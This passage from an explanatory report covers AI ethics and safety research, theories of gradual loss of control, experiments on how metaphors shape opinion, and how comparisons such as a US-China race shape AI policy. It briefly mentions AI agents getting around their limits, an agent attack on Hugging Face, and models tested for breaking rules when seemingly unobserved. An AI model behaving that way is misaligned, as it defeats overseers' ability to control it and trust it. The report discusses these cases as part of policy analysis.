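Ethics and safety researchers also share technical problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out that ethics researchers want to explain automated decisions to the people they affect, while safety researchers want to see what is happening inside a model. Both have to find out how the system reached its output. Safety researchers also study how people could supervise systems that work too fast for them to check, and a nurse with two hundred changes to approve faces a small version of that problem.

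Some remedies are useful against both kinds of danger, while others are useful against only one.

| Remedy | Against wrongful decisions | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps an agency notice that one program is wronging many people | Helps a developer notice that agents are getting around their limits |
| Outside audit | Measures how many accusations are wrong | Tests whether a model breaks rules when it seems unobserved |
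| Liability | Compensates victims and gives agencies a reason to check | Gives developers a reason for caution, but nobody could collect damages after extinction |
| Appeal panels | Correct individual decisions | Little use |
| Limits on training more powerful models | Little use, since Robodebt needed only simple division | Give researchers more time |

Even the shared remedies need competent people to run them. OpenAI had an early warning about its agents before the attack on Hugging Face but failed to understand what it meant. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think regulators' lack of money and expertise is usually the biggest obstacle to such measures. There is also no international authority that could impose them.

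People who disagree about the danger of AI could still vote for the same audit law. *Bridging the gap* uses a legal term for this, an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. But the agreement could break down over details, such as whether an auditor with a limited budget should test benefits software or the newest model.

### Where the concerns compete

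In economics, two goods are complements if having one makes the other more useful, like a printer and ink, and substitutes if one replaces the other. Worries about AI can be complements when they lead to shared institutions. If a government hires AI auditors because it fears extinction, some of them could also examine how its welfare agency uses software. But projects that address different worries are substitutes when they need the same grant or the same year of a researcher's time, whatever surveys find about how the public divides its concern.

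AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, objects that talk of superintelligence gives that topic priority over democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability. It notes that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The figure reflects one funder's priorities, but it does not show that research on present harms lost $336 million, because Open Philanthropy also funds work on pandemics and global health and might have spent the money there instead.

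The two fields are largely separate. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers had touched on both subjects, judging by the keywords in their papers.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports using a language model to score how far 3,536 papers in AI safety and AI ethics engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged, 59 papers as trying to bridge the divide and 32 as attacking the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper on detecting deception in models may simply have no reason to discuss housing discrimination. They accept that keeping the communities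 apart can be useful, because each can then pursue its own ideas. The study does not show that one field grows at the other's expense.

Some policies to prevent catastrophe conflict with efforts to reduce present harms. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of regulators that watch for smaller harms in each sector. She thinks the two are compatible, but strict central control would give a few governments and companies more power and more reason to monitor everyone else. In her own scenario, surveillance and concentrated power help cause the collapse.

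A benefits office could face an even plainer conflict. Suppose its software wrongs one honest claimant in 210, while human clerks wrong one in 100. Someone concerned only with today's claimants would use the software. Someone who accepted the argument of Kulveit and colleagues might keep the clerks, because a government that needs clerks has to take some notice of them. Keeping them would mean more than twice as many wrongful decisions now, to guard against a danger that may never arise. Kulveit and colleagues admit that limits on AI often sacrifice real benefits, and that larger sacrifices give people more reason to get around the limits. They expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps", and say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

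### What could prove it wrong

If every harm counts as a step towards catastrophe, the theory is hard to disprove, because any bad news seems to confirm it and good news can be taken to mean only that the collapse hasn't happened yet. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her account is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that the complexity makes it more realistic. She also proposes simulations and monitoring to find the thresholds at which harms become dangerous, but until someone finds them, the theory rules out very little.

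In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who fight back. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because some protect workers much better than others. Kasirzadeh calls her account a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter, although real frogs usually try to get out.

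This criticism is a little unfair to both. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies with an interest in replacing people would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. The textile workers lost even though they noticed what was happening to them. Jedlička's own forecast isn't reassuring either, since he thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

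Kulveit and colleagues make their version easier to test by suggesting measures such as labour's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns their economic scenario into a chain of events in which AI spreads, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Economists can check each link separately. Labour's share in the United States has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so a steep fall would support the early part of the argument. If governments still protected their citizens' votes and living standards after such a fall, the central claim would be wrong.

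Norway gives some idea of how that might happen, since it grew rich on oil and remained a responsive democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still depends on Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

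## Do metaphors and stories change what people believe?

Critics and defenders of takeover stories both tend to assume that such stories change people's minds. Psychologists started the current debate over whether descriptions can do this with experiments about crime, and later researchers ran similar tests about AI. Their results differ depending on whether they changed a few words in a text, changed its claims, or studied people who had already watched a lot of science fiction.

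### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions contained the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 a year. The students then wrote down what they thought Addison should do about crime.

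A separate group had already said how they would deal with a real beast (hunt it, then cage or kill it) and a real virus (find the source and stop the spread). The students' proposals for crime followed a similar pattern. Of those who read about crime as a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police and jails, compared with 56% of those who read about it as a virus. The rest mainly proposed social reform, such as better schools and a stronger economy.

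Four more experiments, with American adults recruited online, tested what the effect depended on.

| Experiment | Where people met the word | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In phrases throughout the report | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | Once, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | In a separate task, naming a synonym | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | Once, in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
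| 5 | Once, in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

In the last two experiments, the percentages are lower because people chose which of four topics to investigate further instead of proposing a solution. The word made no difference when people only thought of a synonym for it before reading the report, or when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret whatever they read next. For example, the report mentioned the city's weakened "defense systems", which might suggest a wall to someone thinking of a beast and an immune system to someone thinking of a virus.

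Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics. Yet the metaphor's effect in the second and fourth experiments was about twice as large as the gap between Republicans and other participants. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

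### A failed replication and a reply

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the follow-up four times, with 253 people in the Netherlands and then 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. They added a version that described crime only as a "problem". They also wrote versions without phrases like "defense systems", in case these reinforced the metaphor.

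Steen and colleagues found no detectable effect of the metaphors on people's policy preferences in any of their four experiments. They scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

In the first two experiments, Steen and colleagues also asked for people's preferences before the report. Afterwards people favoured enforcement more, whichever word they had read, and in the first American sample the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. The researchers suggest that reading about crime has this effect by itself. This is plausible, but the experiments couldn't test it, because every participant read about crime. The question also changed, from how to reduce crime in the country's top ten cities to how to reduce it in one city where it was rising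 fast.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed the failure on one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement, but when Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people rate it from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), the average was 37, down from 59 in 2011. After reclassifying it as reform, they found that people who read "beast" were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than people who read "virus", both in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one. Under the old classification, the combined results had seemed to show the opposite effect.

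This result is fragile because reclassifying one answer reverses it, and the 2011 ratings came from only 35 people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's other new experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed policy. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and education reform. Among those who read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus", which suggests that the word changed the decision of about one reader in thirteen. The effect was less than half its original size, and it was no longer larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats, which was 22 points in the same experiment.

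Thibodeau and Boroditsky also denied that "problem" was a neutral word. People rated it 58 out of 100 for how severe it made crime seem, compared with 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". The objection is reasonable, but comparing two metaphors shows only whether their effects differ, not whether either changes what people would have thought without it. Critics of *The Terminator* need evidence of such a change, since they believe the film has made people worry about the wrong things.

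### Ninety-one experiments on political metaphors

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it gives a better idea of the usual size of such effects. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) covers 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants in total. It includes only experiments that had a non-metaphorical version, which excludes the 2011 crime study.

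The average effect across the experiments was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

This average combines two kinds of experiment. In some, researchers changed only the words, for instance by describing the euro crisis with war terms such as "under fire" and "casualties". In others, they changed the underlying concept, as when a news story presents an election as a battle of strategies without using any military terms. The average effect was 0.04 for metaphorical words and 0.22 for metaphorical concepts.

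If one person were picked at random from each group and the metaphor had no effect, the person who read it would lean further towards the view it favours 50% of the time. An effect of 0.04 raises this to about 51%, and an effect of 0.22 raises it to about 56%.

Even these figures may be slightly too high, because experiments published in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter. That difference could be due to chance. Metaphors influenced beliefs more than attitudes, and Brugman and colleagues found no clear effect on what people intended to do.

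The larger figure for concepts is also hard to attribute to metaphor alone. An article about candidates' strategies gives different facts from one about their policies, and readers may be responding to those facts. Similarly, an article that presents AI as an arms race will probably report what China is building, while one that presents it as a consumer product will probably report on faults and refunds.

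### Twelve thousand metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They recruited about 1,000 new people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___", then answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they would use it.

The researchers removed answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Robots, including the Terminator, made up 8%. Only 1% of people compared AI to a god, and 57 people, or 0.5%, called it a thief.

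Cheng and colleagues used language models to score each answer for how human, warm and competent it made AI seem. For human-likeness, the model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" counted as human-like. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, friend, assistant, child, robot or god, and fewer to a computer or search engine. The rise in warmth was small in absolute terms, since the average was still only about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

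The metaphors also helped to predict trust in AI. Age, sex, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to 15%, and then adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the same three figures were 10%, 13% and 18%. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it much less.

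This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust. Something else may have caused both. An illustrator who loses commissions to image generators may distrust AI and call it a thief because she lost the work, and persuading her to call it a tool would not bring the work back. Or the trust may come first, and people who already like AI choose a flattering comparison. The order of the questions could also have strengthened the link, because someone who has just written that AI is a thief may feel obliged to say that they don't trust it.

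The changes over time have a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues questioned different people each month, so they couldn't track whether individuals changed their minds. Companies were also releasing more capable assistants during those months, so people may have called AI an assistant more often because they had started using it as one.

Describing AI in human terms also did not always go with trusting it. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot establish cause, but they also advise developers to be careful with words like "friend", which might lead to unwarranted trust. That advice may be sensible, but it depends on a causal link that their survey could not test.

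### Human-like wording and explicit warnings

An experiment can test that link by randomly assigning what people read. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 815 American adults, run between January and May 2026. The researchers used three published articles about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. They turned each set into a packet of seven or eight pages, with one version in human-like language and another in plain language. For instance, people given the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the plain version read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

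Before and after reading the articles, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. They also said whether they thought humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers such as doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, so the remaining participants had evidently read the articles.

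They judged the results with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. For example, a factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does.

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that question, but one weak result among 13 could easily be chance. Hou and colleagues also had people describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and found little sign that reading human-like language made people use more of it themselves.

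The experiment could rule out a large effect more easily than a small one. 366 people read human-like language and 352 read plain language. A simple comparison between these groups can reliably detect an effect of about *d* = 0.2, which is five times the average that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical words. Asking people before and after reading may have made the test more sensitive, but Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect.

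The experiment also tested only one kind of metaphor. Many people already talk about computers "thinking" and may hardly notice the word. The results don't show what would happen if an article called the same system a "parrot" or compared it to Skynet.

A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The excerpts apparently did not change how much responsibility they assigned to users and developers, or their overall view of whether AI would replace workers. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the belief one would most expect such warnings to affect.

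Hou and colleagues had no separate control group for this group and compared its answers only with its earlier ones. People who have just read a series of warnings may guess what the researchers expect. The questions about safety testing were also different the second time, which could explain some of the apparent loss of confidence. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so that result is more convincing.

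Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's claims may matter more than its style. Their results fit this, but one excerpt in the warning packet compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, and that metaphor may have helped persuade readers. To separate the effect of the claims from that of the metaphor, researchers would need a second packet with the same warnings and no such comparisons.

### Killer robots

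The phrase "killer robots" allows a more direct test of a film-like label. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, use the phrase to attract attention. Their opponents accuse them of scaring people with science fiction. In an early survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found equal support for the campaign whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

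Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the effect of films, as they explained in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

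The label again made no difference, and the reminder of science fiction made none on average. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more strongly than others, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions, but they could not control how much science fiction people had already watched. People who watch a lot of it may also read more about technology, or may have already distrusted powerful machines. Other surveys have linked science fiction viewing to attitudes towards AI, but they cannot rule out these explanations either. The effect of the reminder is stronger evidence because Young and Carpenter randomized who received it. It suggests that films can give some people ideas that they use when prompted.

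Young and Carpenter also note that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. This is only weak evidence that films didn't influence them, because hardly any students in the crime study named the metaphor either, though it apparently affected their answers.

Giving people reasons seems to affect their opinions of autonomous weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reports in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that public support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary. This gives people a new claim to consider, which a change of name does not.

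Showing people a whole film in an experiment is a better way to study the effects of stories than asking about past viewing. Appel and colleagues assigned people to watch either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of humanoid robots afterward, and they also appear to have connected such robots more closely with themselves. This suggests that a film can make an unfamiliar technology easier to grasp, as people who defend fiction as a warning hope. But a clear idea of robots can still be wrong, and a single film with a robot in it may have little in common with decades of films in which machines try to wipe out humanity.

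### Measuring years of exposure

These experiments provide some evidence that changing a few words usually has a small effect or none that researchers can detect, while new claims can change at least some opinions within an hour. They provide very little evidence about long exposure, which most critics of takeover stories have in mind. A child who grows up with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and hundreds of headlines about rogue AI takes in far more of this material than participants in any experiment have.

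Polls taken years apart can't show whether films changed what people believe about AI. Concern about AI rose in the Pew surveys between 2021 and 2026, but over the same years Americans were also using chatbots, worrying about their jobs and reading about real incidents, and the surveys can't separate the effect of films from these other influences.

Researchers could come closer by giving several thousand volunteers a free streaming service and randomly assigning each of them to one of three groups. Over a year, one group would watch several series about AI takeover. Another would watch dramas about faulty automation, such as one about a family ruined when a computer falsely accuses them of benefit fraud. The third would watch dramas without any AI. All three would see the same news, so an event like the attack on Hugging Face would not by itself explain a difference between them.

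Every two months, the volunteers would answer the same questions about what AI systems can do, who is to blame when they cause harm and what governments should do about it. Questions about health, crime and prices would be mixed in to make the survey's purpose less obvious. The volunteers would also rank AI against other problems, as a measure of salience. Beliefs do not always lead to action, so the researchers could give everyone a small sum to keep or donate to charities, including some that work on AI. A final survey six months after the viewing ended would show whether any change had lasted.

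The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.1 between two groups at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 4,700 for all three. To detect 0.04, the average for metaphorical words, they would need about 9,800 in each. They would also need to recruit extra people because many would drop out over a year. And they would have to compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who gave up after one episode, because those who finish a series about killer machines probably already liked such stories.

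Even then, the study would measure only the effect of an extra year of viewing. Almost every adult already knows roughly what the Terminator is, so researchers cannot find a group unfamiliar with the idea. An average could also hide a large effect on a few people. Ronald Reagan was one of the millions who saw *WarGames*, and his reaction would have barely changed the average in such a study.

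## How comparisons steer law and policy

Officials, judges and lobbyists have far more influence over AI law than the volunteers in most experiments. The evidence about them is mainly the comparisons they have used in public and the policies they later adopted.

### The race with China

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). People who think of AI as a race see slowing down as losing. Later that month Trump doubted that anyone could come second, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026).

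Comparing AI development to a race favours speed, secrecy and export controls. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, calls for removing rules that hold AI companies back. The comparison favours secrecy because a leader who publishes everything loses the lead. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of chips and some unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its officials said this would keep American companies ahead of their Chinese competitors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*.

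Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned early on about describing AI development as a race. They considered the risks of this language as well as those of an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that might encourage cooperation.

Talk alone could matter because each side's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Suppose two governments each choose between careful and hurried development, and the outcomes are worth this much to each of them:

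| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | 0 |
| Hurry | 8 | 4 |

A government that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. With these invented figures, hurrying becomes the better choice once the government thinks the chance of its rival hurrying is above one in three. A false belief that the other side is racing could therefore start a race that neither side wanted. But if hurrying past a careful rival were worth 12 instead of 8, hurrying would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and correcting false beliefs would change nothing. Much of the dispute over describing AI development as a race depends on which of these situations the United States and China are in.

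Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks false beliefs are a large part of the problem. His 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. A race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), and the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race is mostly between American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

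China's published plans give Ó hÉigeartaigh's view some support. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI through ordinary industries, and China's economic planners compare AI to steam power and electricity. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. However, the article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm his view. China's latest five-year plan does mention exploring ways to develop AGI, and a government could pursue AGI without announcing it.

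American companies have often used the race with China to argue for things they wanted anyway. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

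### The reply that the competition is real

People who defend describing AI development as a race can point to actual conflicts. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted Nvidia chips to China, which he denies. The US government accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale", which China denies. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot has released a model that nearly matched its leading American rivals. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in several areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

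These are good reasons to think that the countries are competing over chips, markets and weapons, but weaker evidence that anyone can win. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the idea of a "clear end point" and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Followers can also copy the leader. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, notes that freely available models have repeatedly closed most of the gap within months.

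In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States and China could both lose an AI race, whereas a race between runners always has a winner. China might overtake the United States, fear of falling behind might start a war, or the winner might lose control of its own AI. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

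Talk of an AI race may already discourage cooperation. The Action Plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that its opening line about "global dominance" made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. But such talk has not prevented cooperation altogether. Moskovsky Komsomolets reported that in September 2026, shortly before Trump's remark about coming second, the White House said it had agreed with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

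### Opposite rules for the same race

The race comparison has been used to argue both for and against restricting chip exports, depending on what counts as winning. Many of Joe Biden's advisers thought the first country to reach AGI might gain a permanent advantage, so the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips. Nvidia, which makes them, agreed. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* also used the comparison to argue against export controls, on the grounds that badly explained controls had led other countries to look for alternatives to American suppliers.

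In January 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its presumption against licensing exports of certain chips to China and began to judge each application separately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands* reported that within months officials were warning that Chinese companies were catching up, and were considering a ban on Chinese models.

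On 19 November the department tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, wherever the data centre is, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The department's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that the government was divided.

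Chip policy changed direction twice while officials continued to describe AI development as a race. The race comparison therefore cannot explain the changes by itself, but it may explain why officials on both sides judged chip sales mainly by their effect on the American lead.

### A nuclear weapon

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons disagree about which part of nuclear history to repeat. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Others want the treaties, inspections and deterrence that came after the bomb. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues suggested that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang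 proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one country dominance.

Maas points out in his review for the Institute for Law & AI that the choice of a model institution also brings in assumptions about the problem. Modeling an AI institution on an atomic energy agency suggests that AI is a danger inspectors must watch, while modeling it on CERN, the European physics laboratory, suggests that AI is a costly kind of research that countries should share.

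Advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons in that few organisations can build the most advanced systems, building them requires scarce equipment, and mistakes could be catastrophic. The comparison fits badly when officials need to count what each side has. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Each side could therefore overestimate its own strength, which makes treaties and deterrence less reliable. The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a "category error" to apply the methods of arms control to a general-purpose technology. But governments can count chips, as the November rule does by adding up computing power across linked data centres. Inspectors could do the same, although they could not tell from a count what the chips were being used for.

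Sabotage is also a doubtful deterrent. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. The comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves out misalignment, since those weapons do not pursue goals of their own.

### A product

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that treats AI largely as a product. It sorts systems by risk and sets stricter obligations for high-risk ones. Treating AI as a product suits software that companies sell to customers who cannot inspect it. Standards and liability have made cars and toys safer, and regulators can apply them to AI without deciding whether a machine can think.

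Product-safety law is less suitable for a chatbot, which has no single purpose to test. It can also miss violations of fundamental rights that do not look like injuries to consumers, according to the Institute for Law & AI review. For example, when a benefits agency uses software and wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud, the software's customer is the agency, not the claimant.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, criticize the AI Act for expecting regulators to identify risks in advance, since a "low-risk" system can do harm in an unexpected setting. They would rather classify systems by how they perform in use. Their criticism is slightly unfair, because the Act also provides for monitoring after sale and lets the European Commission add to the list of high-risk uses.

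### A tool or a mind

Calling AI a tool makes the people who build or use it responsible for what it does, while calling it a mind can give them an excuse. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a grieving customer because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 similarly bars people who built, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

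In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. Critics objected that manufacturers could use this status to avoid liability, and the Commission did not adopt the proposal.

The word "parrot" has much the same effect as "tool", because nobody blames a parrot for what it repeats. It also suggests that the system has narrow limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that the phrase "artificial intelligence" encourages people to see humanlike qualities in software and to expect more of it than it can do. The warning was reasonable, but AI has since become far more capable, and officials who still think of it as a parrot could underestimate it.

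Describing AI systems as minds raises a question of control that is missing when they are described as tools. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems warned of "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed watching whether or not they were conscious, just as an animal that might escape does. Lawmakers can combine the comparisons by holding a company responsible as if its AI were a tool and requiring it to monitor the AI as if it were an animal.

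### Courts and campaigns

Courts have to choose between comparisons more openly than governments do. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot might share some of that protection if judges compare it to a search engine, according to the Institute for Law & AI review. If they compare it to an author instead, its maker could be liable for the false statements it produces.

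In the copyright suits over image generators, the competing comparisons were a collage tool and an art inspector. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled, in a case brought by Getty Images, that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it had learned from, which is close to the art inspector comparison. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce. The rulings concerned different models and different laws. Both comparisons could also be partly right, since a model can learn general patterns from most of its training data and memorise a small part of it.

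In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether training a model on books is like teaching schoolchildren to write. William Alsup made the comparison. Vince Chhabria thought it was a poor one, because a child cannot produce endless competing books. The choice of comparison did not decide who won these two cases. Each judge ruled for the AI company in his case on the training itself, Chhabria largely because the writers who sued had given too little evidence that it would harm the market for their books.

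Lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. Campaigners chose the name "killer robots". By the end of 2024, after more than a decade, they had a UN General Assembly resolution supported by 166 states, but no treaty. By contrast, governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 and antipersonnel mines in 1997. Leading military powers have much more to gain from autonomous weapons than they had from blinding lasers, so the lack of a treaty doesn't show that "killer robots" was a bad name.

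### Three rival narratives

Oldenburg and Papyshev studied broader stories about AI, using one text for each of three groups.

| Group | Text | What the text expects of AI | Governance it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worried about existential risk | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Human extinction, unless governments act | A global "off switch" and strict international limits |
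| Accelerationists, who want faster progress | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Growth that can solve any material problem | Free markets and very little regulation |
| Critics of present harms | The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute | Worse inequality, unless communities gain power | Community control and a right to refuse harmful systems |

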